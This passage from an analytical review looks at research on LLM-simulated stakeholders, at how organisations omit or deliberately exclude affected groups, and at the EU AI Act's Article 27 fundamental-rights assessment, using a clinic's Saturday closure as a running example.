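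But "novelty" is a misleading name for this score, because a risk that all 45 practitioners had missed could not match anything on their list and so earned no credit. The highest-scoring example was the simulated parent's warning that people might rely too much on the chatbot, a risk the practitioners had also raised. Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks matched any that the systems produced, so the systems together seem to have missed more than half, though the matching may have overlooked some.

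A second trial tested whether the network's risks could help people think of further risks. Zhou and colleagues gave 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, a report listing risks of a companion chatbot. Five teams got risks from the practitioners, and six got the same number of risks from the network. Each team then repeatedly asked "If this occurs, what happens next?" and recorded three layers of consequences.

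| Average per team | Practitioners' risks | Network's risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the network's risks also named more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 compared with 2.4). The results are encouraging, but with 11 teams, one or two talkative ones could account for much of the gap, and Zhou and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance. They also counted and sorted the teams' ideas but didn't have anyone judge the quality of those ideas.

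The wording of the reports may also have affected the results. The practitioners' list included short entries such as "Possibilities of scams", while the network's entries were nearly all full sentences, such as "Heavy use could overload the system and cause it to stop working". It is easier to work out what follows from a specific event than from a topic. No team received a list written in the same style by a single model, so the trial can't show whether simulated stakeholders caused the difference.

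Zhou and colleagues list several limits of their study. Simulated stakeholders lack lived experience and may caricature real groups. The researchers could have built their own biases into the results through their choice of prompts and links. The links carry influence in only one direction, while real people influence each other. The researchers tested only one application, and the teams included no clinicians, social workers or other specialists, who might have judged the risks differently.

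### The argument over simulated stakeholders

The main argument for simulated stakeholders is that people consider an absent party more seriously when something speaks for it. The student assembly gives some support for this, since delegates said it happened and two groups acted on it. The teams in the network study read a list of risks instead of hearing from a simulated stakeholder, so their results don't test the claim. Nobody has compared a group that hears from an invented character like Tony with one that reads "small businesses may not be able to afford this". That comparison would help settle the disagreement between the delegates who liked the life stories and the one who wanted only the missing points.

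A more serious concern is that the model may caricature the people it represents. Fulay and Roy cite earlier research in which models predicted the opinions of minority groups less accurately and sometimes exaggerated a group's traits. They may have made this worse by prompting the model to portray someone with little interest in sustainability and not to be "overly polite or positive". The resulting business owner complained about idealistic students, but a real one might support the students' plans and worry only about when deliveries can arrive. Fulay and Roy didn't have local business owners check the text for errors, and they say they therefore don't know how well it represents them.

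Fulay and Roy warn that a bad imitation might also make people take the real group less seriously. No one has measured this, but a student in the study by Seo and colleagues trusted the AI welfare student less after it suggested putting a light in a contact lens. The student said the same mistake would have been understandable from a human welfare student. If a simulated Saturday patient got the clinic's bus routes wrong, the staff might dismiss the problem of weekday access.

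In *PerspectiveCoach*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026) gave 18 software developers a real post about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid. A chatbot asked them to restate the writer's concern in their own words, and pointed out when they copied the post or added their own judgements. Their restatements became more faithful over several attempts, but started out less faithful than those in conversations between two people. The method is useful for understanding stakeholders who have already written something, but it can't identify those the developers have never heard from.

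Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) take another precaution in *ECHO* by collecting judgements about possible harms from people as well as from a model. They argue that a model alone can't capture the experience of those affected. But asking people helps only if they know enough about the situation of those who would be harmed.

Even a perfectly accurate simulation of a stakeholder would have no authority to speak for them. If a model predicted every word the emergency department would say about the clinic's plan, the department still would not have agreed to it. The department might also want to bargain, for example by accepting the closure if the clinic opened on bank holidays. No experiment can settle this objection, because it concerns who has the right to speak for a stakeholder.

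The developers of these tools mostly accept that the output is no substitute for consulting real stakeholders. Zhou and colleagues say that nobody should submit their system's output to regulators as evidence from stakeholders. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which simulated stakeholders debate public policy, and warn that its results are not a consultation with the population. Their system reports disagreements that remain after the debate instead of forcing a consensus, which makes the output harder to mistake for public approval. They have not yet reported a trial with policymakers.

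Organisations could also use simulated stakeholders as an excuse not to invite real ones, but none of these trials followed an organisation to test this. The nearest evidence is that the students in Seo and colleagues' study preferred to question the AI participants even though other students were in the same discussion. A busy manager could be more tempted than those students to ask a simulation, because calling a carer takes more effort than questioning a fellow student. However, if the manager would never have thought of carers, the simulation wouldn't be replacing a call to a real one.

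Supporters reply that a simulation can help an organisation decide whom to invite. Zhou and colleagues argue that if a simulated mental health advocate raises several severe risks, the organisers have a reason to spend money on recruiting a real one. This is sensible, but they didn't recruit anyone to test it. The study of the student assembly also doesn't report that anyone invited a business owner or a member of the facilities staff afterwards.

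The reply also depends on the simulation including the right parties. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that later stages of their system cannot recover a party missing from its original list. If the clinic manager invites only the people a model suggests, and the model omits the food bank, she will omit it too. She could reduce this risk by asking each real guest who else should be there, as Zhou and colleagues did with their simulated roles.

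The manager may not need a simulation to decide whom to invite. The phrase "the emergency department, which may see more patients on Saturdays" is enough to tell her whom to call and why. A simulated nurse with a life story might persuade her to call, but might also leave her feeling that she has already heard the department's side.

A trial could test whether simulated statements replace contact with the missing parties or encourage it. Researchers could give managers facing real decisions a short list of possible missing parties, statements from simulated versions of those parties with life stories, or only the question "Who is missing?". A month later, they would count how many of those parties each manager had contacted and record what new considerations came up. The worry about replacement would be justified if managers who read the simulated statements contacted fewer parties than those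 given only the list, while more contact would show that the life stories were worth including.

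## Studies of organisations and of parties left out on purpose

A manager who reads that a closure might burden the emergency department may still not call the department, because she is short of time or doesn't want to hear the answer. Most of the prompts and tools described so far work only if decision-makers include a missing party once someone mentions it. Research on organisations gives several reasons to doubt that they always do.

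### Forgotten groups and opposed groups

Mills and Sætra (2025), in *Algorithms in the room*, divide the groups missing from decisions about sustainable development into two categories. A group is "omitted, but not opposed" if the decision-maker would take it into account but lacks the time or attention to think of it. For example, an official in a rich country can easily picture a city full of petrol cars, so she invests in electric ones. She may not think of the damage done by mining the minerals they need, or of the people who live near the mines.

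A group is "opposed, whether omitted or not" if the decision-maker would still leave it out after learning all about it. A politician may avoid indigenous groups who seek reparations because the payments would be unpopular. Managers also avoid information that would force them to revisit a bad decision or start a conflict. Mills and Sætra draw these categories from older work on organisations and policymaking. They ran no experiment, so they can't show which category is more common.

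Their second category is wider than deliberate exclusion, which means leaving out a party the decision-maker knows about. Suppose the clinic manager has never thought of the Saturday patients but would ignore them anyway because she has promised her staff free weekends. A reminder would turn the accidental omission into a deliberate exclusion, but the clinic would still close on Saturdays.

The category also combines unwillingness with lack of money. Mills and Sætra include groups that an organisation cannot afford to accommodate, since more information wouldn't help them either. But a grant for weekend staff would solve the problem only if the manager wants to stay open. "Opposed" is a misleading word for a group that is missing only because of the budget.

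### What a reminder can change

When a group has been forgotten, a reminder may be enough to get it considered. If an assistant asks who depends on the Saturday opening, a willing manager adds those patients to her scoring sheet, and their access may count enough to keep the clinic open.

An unwilling manager can answer "nobody", or she can add the patients and give their access a weight of 0.02. With that weight, closing still leads by 0.78 to 0.47, so the patients are no longer omitted from the sheet but are no better off. Mills and Sætra cite a policing study in which officers tended to follow an AI recommendation only when it matched what they already wanted to do.

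The reminder may still help if somebody else sees it. A board that receives the assistant's question along with the manager's answer can ask how she knows that nobody depends on Saturdays. This works only if the board has the power to stop her and doesn't share her view.

The manager could also use the same tool to keep the patients out. Mills and Sætra warn that a decision-maker could present a model's output as evidence that she considered views she never took seriously. They compare this to what the economist Joseph Stiglitz calls a "façade of inclusiveness", in which poorer countries get a seat at trade talks but nobody listens to them. The manager could have a simulated stakeholder speak for the Saturday patients, paste its statement into her board paper under "Patient views", and close as planned. She could run the simulation five times and keep the mildest statement. She could also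 ask who is likely to object, and prepare her replies before they hear about the plan. An honest manager might make nearly all the same requests, so an assistant would have trouble telling the two managers apart.

Mills and Sætra see more promise in giving the tool to the excluded group. An oil company like Exxon Mobil can pay experts to make its case to policymakers, while an indigenous community usually can't. A language model could explain technical documents to the community and help it write in the style officials expect. Mills and Sætra take seriously the main objection, that people once made similar claims about the internet and the printing press. Critics argue that powerful institutions used both to strengthen their position. The oil company can also use the same models and keep its experts. The Saturday patients could draft a good letter to the board in an evening, but they would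 first have to learn about the plan, and a manager who wants them left out has little reason to tell them.

### Companies that know whom they affect

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) report some evidence on whether organisations involve the people they know they affect. They surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, asking each about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them.

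| Group | Said the system affects it | Involved it in development |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

In the top row, about 36 people said their system affected the public, and about 5 had involved the public. So at least about 30 people had not involved the public even though they said their system affected it.

This doesn't prove that they had excluded the public on purpose. The survey offered a list of answers, and some respondents may have recognised the public as an affected group only when they saw it there, as students recognised objectives they had not written down. A team can also consider people without involving them, for example by taking passers-by into account without inviting any to a meeting. The figures also don't measure the rate of omission in decision support, because these respondents build AI systems,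 whereas the clinic manager uses one to make a decision.

The interviews are better evidence of motive. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders told them could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. The interviewees had volunteered and mostly favoured wider participation, so they may have noticed such conflicts more than their colleagues would. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". He had also identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but his managers responded only to the possibility of bad press. A checklist would not have helped that group, because he had already told his managers about the risks.

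Published guidance gives quite different reasons for involving people from those in the survey. Kallina and colleagues reviewed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and charities but no companies. Twenty-six of them recommended participation as a way to share decision-making power more widely. In the survey, only 11% gave a similar reason, that it gives the people affected some control. The most common reason, at 58%, was to understand stakeholders' needs. Among outsiders, companies involved typical users most.

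Timing also limited what outsiders could change. Companies mostly brought them in to test prototypes (42%) or ease of use (41%), and none of the interviewees had set a system's objectives with users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's had set them. A patient who tests the clinic's new weekday booking page can report that a button is too small, but by then it is too late to argue for keeping Saturday appointments.

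### Data that determine what a tool predicts

A lack of data sometimes leads people to drop a consideration that they remember and care about. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, looked for this in ten articles about clinical decision support tools that used machine learning on the written text in patients' records. For each tool, they worked out what it would have to predict to achieve its stated clinical goal, then checked what its developers had trained it to predict. The two didn't match in three of the ten.

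| Decision | Clinical goal | What the tool learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists | Rank patients by the hospital's priority criteria | Past rankings, which did not always follow those criteria |
| Depression during cancer treatment | Find patients whose depression doctors currently miss | Depression that doctors had diagnosed |
| Treatment of lower back pain | Choose the best treatment for each patient | The treatment that patients had been sent to |

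The depression tool shows how a project can overlook the people it is meant to help. If a cancer doctor never noticed a patient's depression, the record contains no diagnosis, so the tool is trained on that patient as an example of someone who is not depressed. Its developers tried several substitutes for the diagnosis, but none worked well enough for the final version.

In all three cases, the developers knew about the problem and discussed it in their articles. The right data would have taken too much time and effort to create. For back pain, they would have had to follow patients long enough to see which treatments worked. They continued because the available data was still useful for other purposes, such as automating part of the process or measuring how much an extra source of information improved predictions.

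Kernahan and colleagues accept that publishing such attempts helps other researchers, but they object more to the summaries. The abstract of the back pain article refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", although nobody had checked whether the treatments helped. A hospital manager who read only the abstract would think the tool took account of whether patients recovered.

The reviewers say they cannot judge how widespread the problem is, so three out of ten is not an estimate of how common it is. They covered a narrow field, and where an article didn't say what a tool needed to predict, they inferred it from the tool's purpose.

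These omissions fit neither category well. The developers had not forgotten that recovery matters, and nothing suggests that they opposed measuring it. A reminder would only have repeated what they had written in their articles. The clinic manager could be in the same position if her booking software records how long patients wait but not how many give up. She might agree that those patients matter and still use waiting time, because it is the only number she has. It would be better to mark their row "not known" and have a receptionist ask everyone who comes in over the next four Saturdays whether they could come on a weekday.

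### Stakeholders in the records of three large projects

Organisations that keep detailed records can search them for neglected parties. In a study funded by the Association for Project Management, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Governance*, used language models to do this for three projects: the Scarborough gas development in Australia, the HS2 railway in Britain and California's high-speed railway. The method had three steps:

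1. Five researchers read the project records and scored, from 1 to 10, how much engagement each stakeholder needed on each issue. The issues came from an existing list of environmental, social and governance concerns.
2. A system built on a language model searched official documents from the same project and counted the different stakeholders linked to a documented event on each issue.
3. The researchers rescaled both sets of results to run from 0 to 1 and plotted them against each other. They treated an issue as proportionate if the two values were within 0.10.

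The study describes this as comparing intended with actual engagement. The "intended" figure is what the researchers judged was needed after reading the records, not what the project teams had planned. The "actual" figure counts the parties that appear, so a party that sent one letter counts as much as one that negotiated for a year.

Xue and colleagues found mismatches in all three projects. They fitted a line to each plot, where a slope of 1 would mean that recorded engagement rose in step with the researchers' scores. The slope was 0.82 for HS2, 1.03 for Scarborough and 1.13 for California. They interpret the HS2 slope as a sign that the project fell behind on issues that needed more engagement. In California, more stakeholders appeared under "long-term commitment" than expected from the scores, and Xue and colleagues say the team might put less effort into it. That advice is risky because,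 if many groups came forward on an issue, the researchers may have underestimated how much it mattered to them.

The rescaling also hides some kinds of neglect, because it turns the lowest count in each project into 0 and the highest into 1. If one project involved 10, 20 and 30 stakeholders on three issues and another involved only 5, 10 and 15, both would get the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The plot can therefore show that a project neglected one issue compared with its others, but not that it neglected stakeholders on all of them.

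The researchers' scores and the system's counts both come from the project's official records, so a party missing from those records can't show up as a gap between them. If no document mentions a farmer who rents a field beside the railway, the researchers give him no score and the system has nothing to count. If he had a stake in all three issues above, leaving him out would lower the counts from 10, 20 and 30 to 9, 19 and 29, and the rescaled values would again be the same.

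Xue and colleagues acknowledge that official documents may under-represent minority and marginalised communities. They think the problem is smaller in these projects, which had to document opportunities for minority-owned businesses and targeted employment programmes. But those documents would show who gained work from a project and might not mention a household that lost its garden to it. They also suggest adding community reports and interviews, which is more useful because people outside the project can name parties its staff never wrote down.

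Even recorded parties can be overlooked. For HS2, the system found 2,435 stakeholders connected through 3,697 events. That network is too large to take in, so users can ask for a short list of "key stakeholders", chosen by how central they are to it. A government department that attended hundreds of meetings will rank far above a residents' group that wrote once. A manager looking for neglected parties would do better to reverse the ranking and start with groups that raised a concern once and never appeared again.

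### A legal duty to name those affected

The manager can close an assistant's question without answering it, but Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, except when the system is for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance.

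The assessment must cover six things:

1. The process in which the organisation will use the system.
2. How long and how often it will use the system.
3. The categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect.
4. The specific risks of harm to those categories.
5. The arrangements for human oversight.
6. What the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

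The organisation sends the results to a national regulator on a standard form and must update the assessment if it considers any of the six to have changed.

The clinic manager almost certainly wouldn't need an assessment to ask a chat assistant about opening hours, because the duty depends on the kind of AI system rather than on how much the decision matters. A public hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to see first would need one.

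The duty was due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed it along with other obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, which criticises the delay, gives December 2027 as the new start for systems that pose high risks to fundamental rights. An explainer from agentliability-eu, written before the law passed, gave 2 December 2027 as the date for Article 27. It is therefore too early to know what organisations will list once they are required to.

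Nothing in Article 27 tests whether a list is complete. The fourth item is something like the check for unassigned stakeholders, because a regulator can see if the hospital has named a group without stating any risk to it. But the hospital has to describe risks only to the groups it has named, and prepare for those risks. If it leaves out patients who speak little of the local language, they will be missing from the third, fourth and sixth items, and the form will still look finished.

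The hospital also doesn't have to ask anyone outside whether the list is right. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page says organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups likely to be affected. A recital explains a law's purpose and doesn't create a duty by itself.

Article 27 lets organisations reuse earlier assessments, which saves time but can repeat old omissions. In similar cases, the hospital may rely on a previous assessment or on one by the system's supplier, which may know very little about the town. The new assessment can also build on one the hospital has already done under data protection law. Such an assessment starts from the personal data a system processes, so it could easily miss a carer whose details are not in that data.

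The duty works as a compulsory category prompt for forgotten groups, and how well it works will depend partly on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to write for it. A specific question about carers would probably reveal more than a box labelled "affected groups".

If the hospital would rather leave a group out, the duty creates a document that somebody can check. For example, if the form omits deaf patients, a regulator can compare it with the complaints the hospital has received from them. Managers may also take a legal duty more seriously than advice. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, only 28% gave legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked it second on average. Concern for compliance could also lead a legal team to write the shortest list that the regulator will accept.

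The hospital also doesn't have to give any particular weight to the interests of a group it names. It could list deaf patients, describe the risk that the system will rank them too low, set up a way to complain and, if it met the Act's other requirements, start using the system the next day.
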